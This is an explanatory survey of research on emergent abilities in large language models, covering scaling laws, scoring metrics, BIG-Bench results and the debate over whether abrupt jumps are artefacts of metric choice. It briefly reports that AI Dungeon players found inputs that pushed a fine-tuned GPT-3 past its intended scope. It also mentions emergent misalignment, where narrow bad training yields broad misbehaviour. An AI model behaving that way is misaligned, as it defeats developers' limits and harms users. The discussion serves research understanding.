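# Emergent abilities in large language models: the main papers compared

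## What counts as an emergent ability, and how it is measured

An emergent ability of large language models is one that small models lack and larger models have. The term took hold after *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gathered dozens of tasks, from three-digit addition to exam questions, on which models up to a certain size did no better than guessing and larger ones did well. This raised the worry that dangerous abilities could also appear without warning as developers train larger models. Other researchers soon disputed the finding, and much of the dispute is about how to score an answer and what to plot the score against.

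### Pretraining, loss and scale

A language model is a function that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its parameters are adjustable numbers that start out random. During pretraining, an algorithm runs the model over a huge body of text, compares its probabilities with the token that comes next, and adjusts the parameters to make that token a little more probable. Nobody programs in the rules of grammar or addition. GPT-3, which Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

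Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate it at about six operations per parameter per training token. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, that gives roughly 3 × 10²³ operations.

Pretraining loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity, measures how well the training has gone. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next in text it did not train on. A token given a probability of 1 has a loss of 0, a probability of one half gives 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.3. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that spread its probability evenly over all of them would have a loss of 10.8. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of one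 in nine for the right token.

Loss falls very regularly as developers add parameters, data or compute. Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion (not counting the table that turns tokens into numbers) and found that, when nothing else limits a model, loss follows the power law L = (N_c/N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a fitted constant. Each doubling of N multiplies the loss by 0.95, so halving the loss takes about nine thousand times as many parameters. On logarithmic axes this law is a straight line, and Brown and colleagues extended the line for compute by two more orders of magnitude with at most a slight departure.

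A fuller formula came from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who fitted it to over 400 models:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

D is the number of training tokens. E is a floor that no model can go below, because text is partly unpredictable, and the other two terms are penalties for too few parameters and too little training. A developer can therefore make up for fewer parameters with more training tokens, or the reverse. Hoffmann and colleagues used fewer parameters and more tokens for Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. "Larger" can mean more parameters or more compute, and a model with more parameters doesn't always use more compute.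 The formulas are also only fits to data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, since different regimes can have different slopes.

There are several partial explanations for why loss should follow a power law. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, call first-principles explanations limited even in simple settings. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derive the power law for training data from two measurable properties of text. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−β), and the uncertainty about the next token, given n earlier tokens, falls towards its floor as n^(−γ). A sample of P tokens carries statistical noise of about 1/√P, which hides any weaker correlation, so the distance from which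 a model can usefully draw information grows as P^(1/(2β)). The loss above the floor therefore falls as P^(−γ/(2β)). This prediction has no free parameters, and models trained on short stories and on Wikipedia articles closely matched it. The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns whatever lies within that distance, which Cagnetta and colleagues expect to fail for shallow networks.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes another account, in which a model must learn many separate tasks. If the weights of those tasks follow a power law, the total loss does too. Even if the model learned each task suddenly, the sum over thousands of them would still be smooth, so a smooth loss curve doesn't show whether any particular ability arrives smoothly.

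### Turning an answer into a score

Loss measures how well a model predicts text in general, so testing whether it can add requires giving it sums. Brown and colleagues popularised few-shot prompting, in which the tester gives the model some solved examples, typically 10 to 100 in their case, followed by an unsolved one, and the model continues the text without any change to its parameters. With a single example the method is called one-shot prompting, and with only an instruction, zero-shot. In-context learning is a model's use of such examples to do a task it was not specifically trained for. The examples can make a large difference. When asked to restore words with stray punctuation between the letters, GPT-3 got 67% right with few-shot prompting and 8% with zero-shot. A score therefore describes how a model performs with a particular prompt.

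On multiple-choice questions, the tester usually compares the probabilities the model gives to the options and takes the most probable option as its answer. With four options, random guessing scores 25%, which is called the chance level. A model that scores 25% has shown no ability. When the model has to write the answer out, the chance level is practically zero.

One of GPT-3's arithmetic tests includes the question "What is 48 plus 76?" The answer is 124. Suppose a model fails to carry the 1 and writes 114, a kind of mistake that Brown and colleagues often found. Exact match, the metric they used for arithmetic, gives 114 a zero, the same score it would give 900. Partial-credit metrics distinguish between the two answers. For example, token edit distance, as defined in an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counts the tokens one must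 add, delete or change to reach the right answer. If each digit is one token, 114 is one edit away and 900 is three.

For multiple-choice questions, the usual partial-credit metric is the Brier score. For each question, it sums the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and the ideal probability (1 for the right option, 0 for the others). It then averages these sums over the questions, and a lower score is better. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options scores 0.75. A model that gives 0.3 to the right option, 0.4 to one wrong option and 0.15 to each of the other two scores 0.695. Its top choice is still wrong, so accuracy stays at zero, but the Brier score improves.

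Metrics that give partial credit can mislead too. On four-option questions, a model that puts all its probability on one option at random has an average Brier score of 1.5. It could halve that score by spreading its probability evenly, without knowing any more about the subject. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) warns that a falling Brier score does not always mean a model has improved at the task. CSET also notes that all-or-nothing metrics are often the ones that matter in practice. An almost correct sum, for example, is of little use to the person who needed it.

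### Abrupt and unpredictable

Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. Read literally, that would include a score that rises gradually from zero over a thousandfold increase in size. CSET points out that the definition includes neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although Wei and colleagues clearly meant both. In practice, they count an ability as emergent if performance, plotted against scale, stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses this test. Applying it takes judgement. Wei and colleagues sorted the 210 tasks of BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of tests for language models, by hand, because they thought any fixed cut-off for "near-random" would be just as subjective. Two of them had to agree on every task they labelled emergent.

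Abruptness depends on the curve's shape, while unpredictability also depends on what data the forecaster had and when. Wei and colleagues infer unpredictability from abruptness, arguing that if small models lack an ability, nobody can predict it by extrapolating from them. That follows only if the forecaster extrapolates the same score that shows the abrupt change.

A model's accuracy on a multiple-choice question can jump abruptly even when the probabilities it gives the options change steadily. Suppose the right option starts with a probability of 0.20 and the strongest wrong one with 0.40, and each tenfold increase in compute raises the first by 0.05 and lowers the second by 0.05. The two are equal after two such increases, and at that point accuracy on the question flips from 0 to 1. Anyone who had plotted both probabilities for the smaller models could have predicted where they would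 cross. Wei and colleagues found a hint of this steady change on six BIG-Bench tasks, where loss kept improving at model sizes that still scored near chance on the ordinary metric. They added that the loss curves gave no straightforward way to predict where the jump would come.

Abilities that improve smoothly can also surprise people. CSET describes a forecasting competition run by Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley, in which participants in 2021 badly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks by 2022. Forecasters can make this mistake even when progress is smooth, because they may misjudge the rate of improvement or how much developers will spend. An ability that nobody thought to test can also grow steadily for years and still surprise everyone. Researchers devised the metrics that smooth out some famous jumps only after the jumps were known, so, as CSET observes,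 it is unclear whether anyone could have used those metrics in advance.

### The looser sense

The word "emergent" is much older than language models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) traces it to the philosopher George Henry Lewes in 1877 and credits the physicist Philip Anderson with popularizing it. In his 1972 essay "More Is Different", Anderson argued that "entirely new properties appear" at each level of complexity, and that one cannot predict them by extrapolating from a few particles. In 1982 John Hopfield applied the idea to neural networks, proposing that useful computation, such as recalling a stored memory, can arise from the collective behaviour of many simple, equivalent units. Wei and colleagues cite Anderson's essay as the root of their definition, but they introduced the requirement that a score rise above chance level at some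 threshold of scale.

In a looser use that remains common and is closer to Hopfield's, an ability is emergent if a model learns it without being explicitly trained to. By that standard, as CSET says, everything a neural network learns is emergent. GPT-3's ability to answer trivia questions is emergent in this sense, but it fails Wei and colleagues' test because accuracy rises smoothly with model size. The word also has the looser sense in "emergent misalignment", the finding that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave broadly. Krakauer and colleagues, whom Berti and colleagues follow, are stricter than both the looser use and Wei and colleagues' test, because they require a simplified internal mechanism that explains the behaviour.

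### What goes on the horizontal axis

Wei and colleagues plotted their main results against training compute and again against parameter count. The curves had similar shapes because compute and parameter count rise roughly together within most model families, though they need not do so across families. On MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects, Gopher and Chinchilla both score above chance only in their largest versions. Those versions differ by a factor of four in parameter count but used nearly the same amount of training compute.

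Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beats chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA, with 137 billion, do not. It also used less compute than either. The abilities are present in the smaller model and absent in the larger ones, so the definition only works within a family of models trained alike. Wei and colleagues accept this limit, writing that the threshold is not a fixed property of an ability and may fall with better data.

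A logarithmic axis can also make a steady trend look like a threshold. Suppose a score rises by one point for every billion parameters. On an ordinary axis, it forms a straight line. On the logarithmic axis that researchers normally use, models of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters are equally spaced but score 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, so the curve stays nearly flat and then rises sharply. Real abilities need not follow this rule, but the axis can distort other steady trends in the same way. Gaps between model sizes add to the effect. The GPT-3 series has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and the Chinchilla series on the MMLU graph goes from 7 to 70 billion, with 66 times the compute. A line between two such points will look steep whether the ability improved gradually or suddenly between them.

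Du and colleagues plot performance against pretraining loss instead. With the training text, tokenization and architecture held fixed, their models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters fell on one curve for each task, so they could use checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training, to fill the gaps between sizes. On MMLU the score stayed at about 25% until the loss had fallen to around 2.2, and then climbed gradually. Wei and colleagues, who studied different models, also found a flat stretch, but with a sharp rise after it. Du and colleagues redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent at higher loss and present at lower loss. However, loss depends on the text and the tokenization, which makes comparisons between model families unreliable.

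Emergence can also be measured across training steps within a single model. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports abilities that appear abruptly, at steps that vary at random, while pretraining loss falls smoothly. Such a jump is different from a jump between models. If an ability appears within a few steps, but early in one training run and late in another, comparing finished models shows only which of them had it when training stopped. Plotted against model size, the results could show a clear threshold or an irregular scatter.

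## The first reports of abrupt jumps, 2022

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on ten arithmetic tasks in 2020 and plotted accuracy against model size. They noticed a significant jump between the second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, and the largest, with 175 billion. The largest model got every two-digit addition right, along with 80.2% of three-digit additions and 94.2% of three-digit subtractions. In 2022 three papers collected similar jumps from many tasks and tried to draw general conclusions about them. The three papers used mostly the same models and some of the same curves.

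### Smooth loss, abrupt tasks

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, contrasted the steady fall in loss reported by Kaplan and colleagues with three tasks on which scores had jumped abruptly. On three-digit addition, every GPT-3 model with fewer than 6 billion parameters was right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter model reached 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. On MMLU, Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, a little above the 25% chance level, and the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. The third task was program synthesis, or writing short programs to solve problems. A Google model with 68 billion parameters wrote working programs 6% of the time and one with 138 billion did so 13% of the time, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in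 model size.

Some of these jumps are steeper than others. In the programming case, the score roughly doubled when the parameter count doubled, so the logarithmic axis alone could explain the bend in the curve. GPT-3's accuracy on addition rose tenfold between 13 and 175 billion parameters, slightly less than the parameter count did. Accuracy grew faster than parameter count at smaller sizes, between the models that scored under 1% and the one that scored 8%.

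Ganguli and colleagues wrote that it is not clear when or why an ability jumps, but they could explain how a jump can coexist with smooth loss. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the overall loss barely changes, much as the weather on a given day varies more than the average for the season. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and the loss on those tokens drops from 2.3 to 0.1. The probability the model gives to the right answer rises from one in ten to nine in ten, but its average loss falls by only 0.00002. This is no reason to expect a jump on addition in particular, or at any particular model size.

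This combination worried them. Because loss is predictable, a company can work out in advance how much a larger training run will reduce it, which makes the investment less risky and encourages the company to go ahead. But the company finds out only after training which specific abilities the model has, and some of them may be harmful.

Ganguli and colleagues also described surprises that don't depend on a threshold. The makers of the video game AI Dungeon trained GPT-3 further for fantasy role-play, and players then found inputs that got it to discuss any topic. In their own experiment, Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, using a dataset on more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. They think nobody should use a language model for this, but chose it as a plain example of a harmful ability that can grow unnoticed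 because nobody has thought to ask for it.

### BIG-Bench and the shape of a curve

In June 2022, Srivastava and colleagues introduced BIG-Bench, a benchmark of more than 200 tasks, in *Beyond the Imitation Game*, which had contributors from 132 institutions. According to *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, a newsletter article on the project, the tasks had to make sense to people, be too hard for the models of the day and not be solvable by memorizing the internet. In one task, the model has to find the chess move that wins the game, and in another it has to name the film that a row of emojis represents.

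Srivastava and colleagues tested GPT-3, PaLM and BIG-G, a Google family modelled on LaMDA. BIG-G includes dense models with 2 million to 137 billion parameters, and sparse models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, also found results for Gopher in the project's public records. People did the tasks too, and could search the internet. The best of them beat every model on every task, though a few models beat the average person. On questions about Hindu mythology, where guessing scores 25%, the best model got about 76% and the average person about 61%.

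Averaged over tasks, size helped slowly. BIG-G's accuracy on multiple-choice tasks, with three solved examples in the prompt, went from nearly 33% with a few million parameters to around 42% with over a hundred billion. Individual tasks followed very different curves, and Srivastava and colleagues devised two numbers to sort them, linearity and breakthroughness. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, restate the formulas. Let y₁, y₂, …, yₙ be the scores of a family's models in order of size. The overall change I is the highest score minus the lowest, with a plus sign if the highest belongs to the larger of the two models and a minus sign if it belongs to the smaller. Then:

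linearity = I / √(mean of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

Both numbers divide the overall change in score by a typical step from one model to the next. Linearity uses the root mean square of the steps, and breakthroughness uses the median. A single large step raises the root mean square but hardly affects the median, so it lowers linearity and leaves breakthroughness high. Berti and colleagues give the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90%. The overall change is 85 points, in steps of 5, 10 and 70. The median step is 10, so breakthroughness is 8.5. The root mean square is about 41, so linearity is 2.1. If the steps had been equal, both numbers would be 3, which is the highest linearity that four models can have.

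Neither number depends on the absolute size of the rise. Scores of 25, 25, 25.1 and 27% have a breakthroughness of 20, more than twice that of the jump to 90%, although a two-point rise may be noise. The formulas also don't include the difference in size between models, so GPT-3's thirteenfold increase in parameter count counts as one step, just as a doubling would. With only three model sizes, as in PaLM, the two numbers are always equal, because there are two steps and the median of two numbers is their mean. Breakthroughness is therefore informative only for families with many sizes.

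Tasks with high breakthroughness included detecting figures of speech, identifying chemical elements and an arithmetic task called modified arithmetic. Ye and colleagues name two tasks with high linearity, factual questions from the database Wikidata and "linguistic mappings", such as putting verbs into the past tense. Srivastava and colleagues observed that tasks with steady improvement often rely on knowledge or memorization, while those that break through often involve several steps or a brittle metric, which gives no credit to an answer with one small mistake. When they rescored tasks with metrics that give partial credit, some of the abrupt jumps disappeared. Tasks that rely on knowledge don't always improve steadily, since Wei and colleagues list questions on Hindu mythology among the tasks that jump.

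### Where tasks left chance level

Wei and colleagues published their survey in August 2022. They searched existing results for abilities that met their definition and trained no models of their own. For tasks with few-shot prompting, they used results from five model families: GPT-3, LaMDA, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM. They presented these results in eight graphs, four of them from BIG-Bench. On modified arithmetic, which covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and LaMDA until about 10²³. The other BIG-Bench graphs covered transliterating from the International Phonetic Alphabet, unscrambling words, and answering questions in Persian.

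Another graph showed results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model answers truthfully where people often hold false beliefs. The questions were chosen to be hard for GPT-3 models, none of which beat chance, but the largest Gopher model scored more than 20% above it. The last three graphs covered MMLU, grounded conceptual mappings (learning what a word such as "north" refers to in a small world drawn with text) and Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

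For each of several tasks, the table lists the smallest model that Wei and colleagues found to perform above chance, and the next smaller model in the same family. B stands for billion parameters, and compute is measured in operations.

| Task | First model above chance | Its training compute | Next smaller model | Its training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classification | Gopher 7.1B | 1.3 × 10²² | 1.4B | 2.5 × 10²¹ |
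| Addition and subtraction, 3 digits | GPT-3 13B | 2.3 × 10²² | 6.7B | 1.2 × 10²² |
| Addition and subtraction, 4–5 digits | GPT-3 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ | 13B | 2.3 × 10²² |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ | 13B | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Grounded conceptual mappings | GPT-3 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ | 13B | 2.3 × 10²² |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher 280B | 5.5 × 10²³ | 7.1B | 1.3 × 10²² |
| MMLU, 30 subjects | Chinchilla 70B | 5.6 × 10²³ | 7.1B | 8.5 × 10²¹ |
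| Word in Context | PaLM 540B | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 62B | 2.9 × 10²³ |

The gap in compute between neighbouring models varies widely. It is a factor of two for three-digit sums and a factor of 43 for TruthfulQA.

The table lists three-digit addition at 13 billion parameters, where accuracy was 8%, because that is well above chance for a written answer. Ganguli and colleagues drew attention to the rise to 80% at a larger size. Smaller models have since become able to add. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that pretrained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters got between 98.5 and 100% of simple additions right with no further training.

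Results on the Word in Context benchmark show that a flat scaling curve can be misleading. The largest GPT-3 model did not beat chance when given one solved example. Brown and colleagues suspected that the cause was GPT-3's design, which predicts each token only from earlier ones, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Chinchilla did not beat chance either. PaLM kept the one-directional design but rose above chance at 540 billion parameters, with eight times GPT-3's training compute. Wei and colleagues therefore regarded tasks on which every model still scored at chance as prime candidates for the next jumps. They also warned that some abilities may never emerge, and that others may emerge but level off at low performance.

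### Falling loss beneath flat accuracy

Wei and colleagues checked whether models were making progress that their metrics didn't capture, using six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's score jumps. The model writes its answer in three of them (modified arithmetic, phonetic transliteration and word unscrambling) and picks an option in the other three (on logical arguments, sports and figures of speech). Models trained with up to about 10²² operations scored close to chance on all six.

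The loss on the correct answers still fell. On the three tasks with written answers, though, the loss curve also bent sharply at the model size where the score jumped, so changing the metric made the jump less abrupt but did not entirely remove it.

On the multiple-choice tasks the result is harder to interpret, because the loss fell for the wrong options as well as the right one. Wei and colleagues attribute this to larger models giving less extreme probabilities, which can lower both losses even though the probabilities of the options must add up to 1. For example, a model that knows nothing might give 0.999 to one of two options at random. Half the time the right option gets 0.001, a loss of 6.9, and half the time it gets 0.999, a loss of almost 0. The average is about 3.5, and it is the same for the wrong option. If the model instead gives each option 0.5, both average losses drop to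 0.69, although the model still knows nothing. A falling loss on such a task may therefore show only that the model has become less overconfident.

The gap between the right and wrong options is more informative. In Wei and colleagues' three tasks, this gap opened up at a certain model size, and accuracy rose substantially as the gap widened. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) reports a similar pattern on six BIG-Bench tasks with high breakthroughness, using perplexity (the exponential of the loss). For models of 30 and 175 billion parameters, the gap began to widen when perplexity on held-out text fell below 8, and accuracy climbed steeply from the same point. On 12 tasks with high linearity, accuracy climbed gradually. The evidence on logical arguments is thin because the task has only 32 questions.

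### Jumps that survived partial credit

Wei and colleagues also replotted results for three tasks with written answers (modified arithmetic, phonetic transliteration and identifying chemical elements), using every metric that BIG-Bench provides for them. The metrics included BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases an answer shares with the correct one, and BLEURT, in which a trained model rates how similar the two are. They found a jump on all three tasks with every metric. They concluded that exact match does not fully explain the jumps, and pointed out that many other jumps occur on multiple-choice tasks, which don't use exact match.

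This evidence is stronger for transliteration than for the other two tasks. The answer to a sum is a single number and the name of an element is a single word, so a metric that scores word by word can't give partial credit. An answer of 114 instead of 124, for example, scores zero on BLEU. Wei and colleagues left out word unscrambling for this reason. A transliterated sentence contains many words and can earn partial credit, so a jump there is harder to blame on all-or-nothing scoring. Berti and colleagues mention a similar case from Steinhardt, who found a sudden rise in the BLEU score for French-to-English translation.

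Another problem with the chemical elements task is that Wei and colleagues present it as a jump in this check but list it as smoothly improving in their manual classification of BIG-Bench tasks.

### Which tasks jump

Wei and colleagues found few compelling explanations for why abilities emerge as they do. Besides the choice of metric, they suggested two possible reasons. The number of layers a model needs may grow at least in proportion to the number of sequential reasoning steps in a task, because a model processes its input one layer at a time. Answering factual questions without looking anything up may require enough parameters to store the facts.

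Their classification of BIG-Bench allows a rough test of these ideas. Of the 210 tasks, they judged that performance jumped on 67, improved smoothly on 58 and stayed at chance for every model on 45. The other 40 fit none of these categories, for example because they had too few questions or because the score was unrelated to model size. Each task's contributors had also tagged it with keywords. If the number of steps were the main cause, jumps should be most common among tasks tagged for logic, mathematics or multi-step reasoning.

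The task keywords with the highest share of jumps were analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. The share was not particularly high for logical reasoning and was relatively low for arithmetic and mathematics, although arithmetic had supplied some of the first examples. Many multi-step tasks stayed flat, possibly because their thresholds lay beyond the largest models. MMLU showed a similar pattern. Between the second-largest and largest models of Gopher and Chinchilla, scores rose most in the humanities and social sciences and least in science and mathematics. Most keywords covered fewer than 20 tasks, so the shares are rough, and Wei and colleagues saw no clear trend in them.

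### The list of 137 abilities

The often-repeated figure of 137 emergent abilities comes from Wei's blog post *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, which extended the paper's list of examples. The longer list includes 67 BIG-Bench tasks, 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, 7 tasks from other papers, and 12 techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting, that help only models above a certain size. Berti and colleagues refer readers to the paper's appendix for the full list, but the appendix contains only the BIG-Bench tasks.

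These are far from 137 independent findings. Arithmetic appears as a BIG-Bench task and again as two entries from the GPT-3 paper. All 51 MMLU subjects rest on results from one model family, Chinchilla, which Wei and colleagues' table had credited with 30. The subjects also share a multiple-choice format, and Zhao and colleagues attribute MMLU's abrupt rise to models learning to answer in the required form. If they are right, the list could count a single change in a model dozens of times, once for each subject it improved.

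The curves also come from very few models. Wei and colleagues' data include 13 sizes of LaMDA and 8 of GPT-3, but only 4 each of Gopher and Chinchilla and 3 of PaLM. Excluding the 12 techniques, their list has 125 tasks, and for 96 of them the model they name as the first to show the ability is the largest in its family. Each of these curves is flat until its last point, and the family has no larger model to test whether the rise continues or levels off. For the 25 BIG-Bench tasks that emerge with the largest PaLM model, the flat part of the PaLM curve has two points. Zhao and colleagues note that researchers rarely train several models of the same size from different random seeds, so each point usually comes from a single training run.

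## Jumps produced by the choice of metric

In 2022 Wei and colleagues considered whether all-or-nothing metrics cause the jumps and judged this "at best an incomplete explanation". Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made it the main explanation. They argue that a model's chance of getting each token right improves steadily with scale, and that the jump appears because researchers give credit only for a perfect answer. They define an emergent ability as a change that is both sharp and unpredictable. If they are right, a better choice of metric would show improvement that is both gradual and predictable.

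According to Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), the idea came from Schaeffer, then a Stanford graduate student, who noticed during a lecture that many of the claimed abilities appeared only under certain metrics. The paper won one of the two outstanding main-track paper awards at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*, 2023).

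### From loss to exact match

The derivation starts from a scaling law. Suppose the loss per token on some task falls as a power of the parameter count N:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is negative. Because loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token, that probability is

p(N) = exp(−loss(N)) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

and it climbs towards 1 as the model grows. Exact match on an answer of L tokens requires all L to be right. If the chance of getting one token right doesn't depend on the others, the probabilities multiply:

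exact match ≈ p^L

Token edit distance counts the wrong tokens instead. Leaving aside missing and surplus tokens, the expected number is

expected errors ≈ L(1 − p)

For an answer of ten tokens, the two metrics compare as follows.

| Probability of each right token | Loss per token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
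| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

From the first row to the second, the model's average number of mistakes falls from five to two, but exact match rises by only 11 points. From the second row to the third, the average falls from two to 0.5, and exact match rises by 49 points. Someone who looks only at exact match would therefore miss most of the improvement and see the rest as a sudden jump.

Schaeffer and colleagues describe two other causes. One is a test set too small to register low scores. A model with a true score of 0.001 will get none of 100 questions right about nine times in ten, and will seem to lack the ability. The other is a shortage of large models, which leaves wide gaps in the part of the curve where the score is rising.

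"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" acknowledges in a footnote that its assumption of independent token errors is false, but defends it because the resulting curves resemble the published ones. The assumption has a large effect on exact match. If each token has a 0.8 chance of being correct and errors are independent, exact match on ten tokens is 0.11. If the model instead gets either the whole answer right or every token wrong, exact match is 0.8, and partial credit adds no information. Errors on real sums probably fall between these two cases, since a forgotten carry can make a single digit wrong and a misread number can make them all wrong.

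### How steep the formula's jumps are

If the loss follows a power law, a longer answer shifts the exact-match curve along the logarithmic axis without making it steeper. Substituting the expression for p into p^L gives exp(−L(N/c)^α), where the factor L only changes the constant c. A ten-token answer therefore has the same curve as a one-token answer, shifted to larger models. The share of correct tokens also follows the one-token curve, so partial credit starts to rise at model sizes where exact match is still flat, but it rises just as steeply.

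In AIhub's interview *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), Miranda said that the formula gives a sharp rise even when the answer is one token long. He took this as a sign that sharpness is built into accuracy as a metric. But for a single token, the expected number of errors is one minus the accuracy, so switching from accuracy to expected errors can't remove a jump.

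The steepness depends on the exponent α. To go from 10% to 90% exact match, the loss has to fall 22-fold, whatever the length of the answer. With the exponent of −0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for text in general, this would take more than 10¹⁷ times as many parameters, which is too gradual to call a jump. ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), a set of slides from Stanford, includes a curve described as very discontinuous, but it uses an exponent of magnitude 10, so doubling the parameter count divides the loss by about a thousand. For the formula to produce the jumps seen in practice, the loss on the task's tokens must fall much faster than the loss on ordinary text.

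The choice of metric apparently produced GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 8%, and Berti and colleagues give about 1% for the next smaller model, with 6.7 billion parameters. Fitting Schaeffer and colleagues' formula to these two scores gives an α of about −0.91 and a forecast of 79% at 175 billion parameters. The actual score was 80%. This is good evidence for their account of one of the best-known jumps, but the forecast is fragile because it rests on only two scores. It would have been 87% if the smaller model had scored 0.5%, and 64% if it had scored 2%.

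In the same fit, an exponent of −0.91 means that the loss on the digits of a sum nearly halved with each doubling of parameters, while the loss on text in general fell by about 5%. The choice of metric can explain the long flat stretch before the jump, but not why the model improved so much faster at addition than at predicting text in general.

### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, because anyone could query them. In March 2023 OpenAI offered them in four sizes, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying two two-digit numbers and adding two four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt.

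Performance on both tasks jumped under exact match when the answer had four or five digits. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same outputs with token edit distance, and performance improved smoothly with model size. The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to answer length, as the formula predicts. With more test questions, every model scored above chance even on exact match, and the scores fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer.

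The outputs were identical, so the change of metric alone changed the shape of the curve. The smoothness of the new curve is harder to judge, because it has only four points and the largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. Berti and colleagues see irregularities in the edit-distance curves for several answer lengths, and they criticize the lack of error bounds or a statistical test for the claimed match between formula and data.

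They also object to the graph that accompanies the larger test set. Its vertical axis is logarithmic, so a rise from 10% to 100% takes up the same height as a rise from 0.01% to 0.1%. On longer answers, the accuracy of GPT-3 models still goes from under 10% at around 10 billion parameters to nearly 100% at the largest size. A logarithmic axis is the right way to show that the small models score above zero and that scores fall geometrically with length, but the jump remains for anyone asking whether a model can do the sum. More test questions make the low scores measurable, which could help a forecaster, but they don't change the high scores.

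Plotting results on a logarithmic horizontal axis might create apparent jumps. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replotted the modified arithmetic task on a linear axis and found the same spike between about 7 and 13 billion parameters.

Berti and colleagues also doubt that edit distance measures skill at arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. If each digit is a token, the answers 2724 and 9725 each have one wrong token, so edit distance gives them the same score, even though the first is off by 7,000 and the second by 1.

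A common defence of partial credit is that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* gives the example that 376 is a much more accurate answer to 100 plus 278 than −9.34 is. That is true of numerical distance, but under edit distance 376 and 978 are equally good attempts at 378, because each has one wrong digit. This weakens the defence, though not the finding that the models got more digits right as they grew. A metric based on numerical distance might well give a third curve, and Schaeffer and colleagues' derivation wouldn't predict its shape, because the derivation is about counting tokens.

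### BIG-Bench and LaMDA

Other model families with reported jumps were closed to outsiders, so Schaeffer and colleagues turned to published BIG-Bench results. They reasoned that a real ability should show up under any reasonable metric, and an artefact only under some. For each combination of task, metric and model family, they calculated the breakthroughness, which they called the emergence score. Possible jumps appeared under at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. In Wei's hand-labelled list, the jumps occurred under 4 metrics, and more than 92% of them occurred under two, exact match and accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

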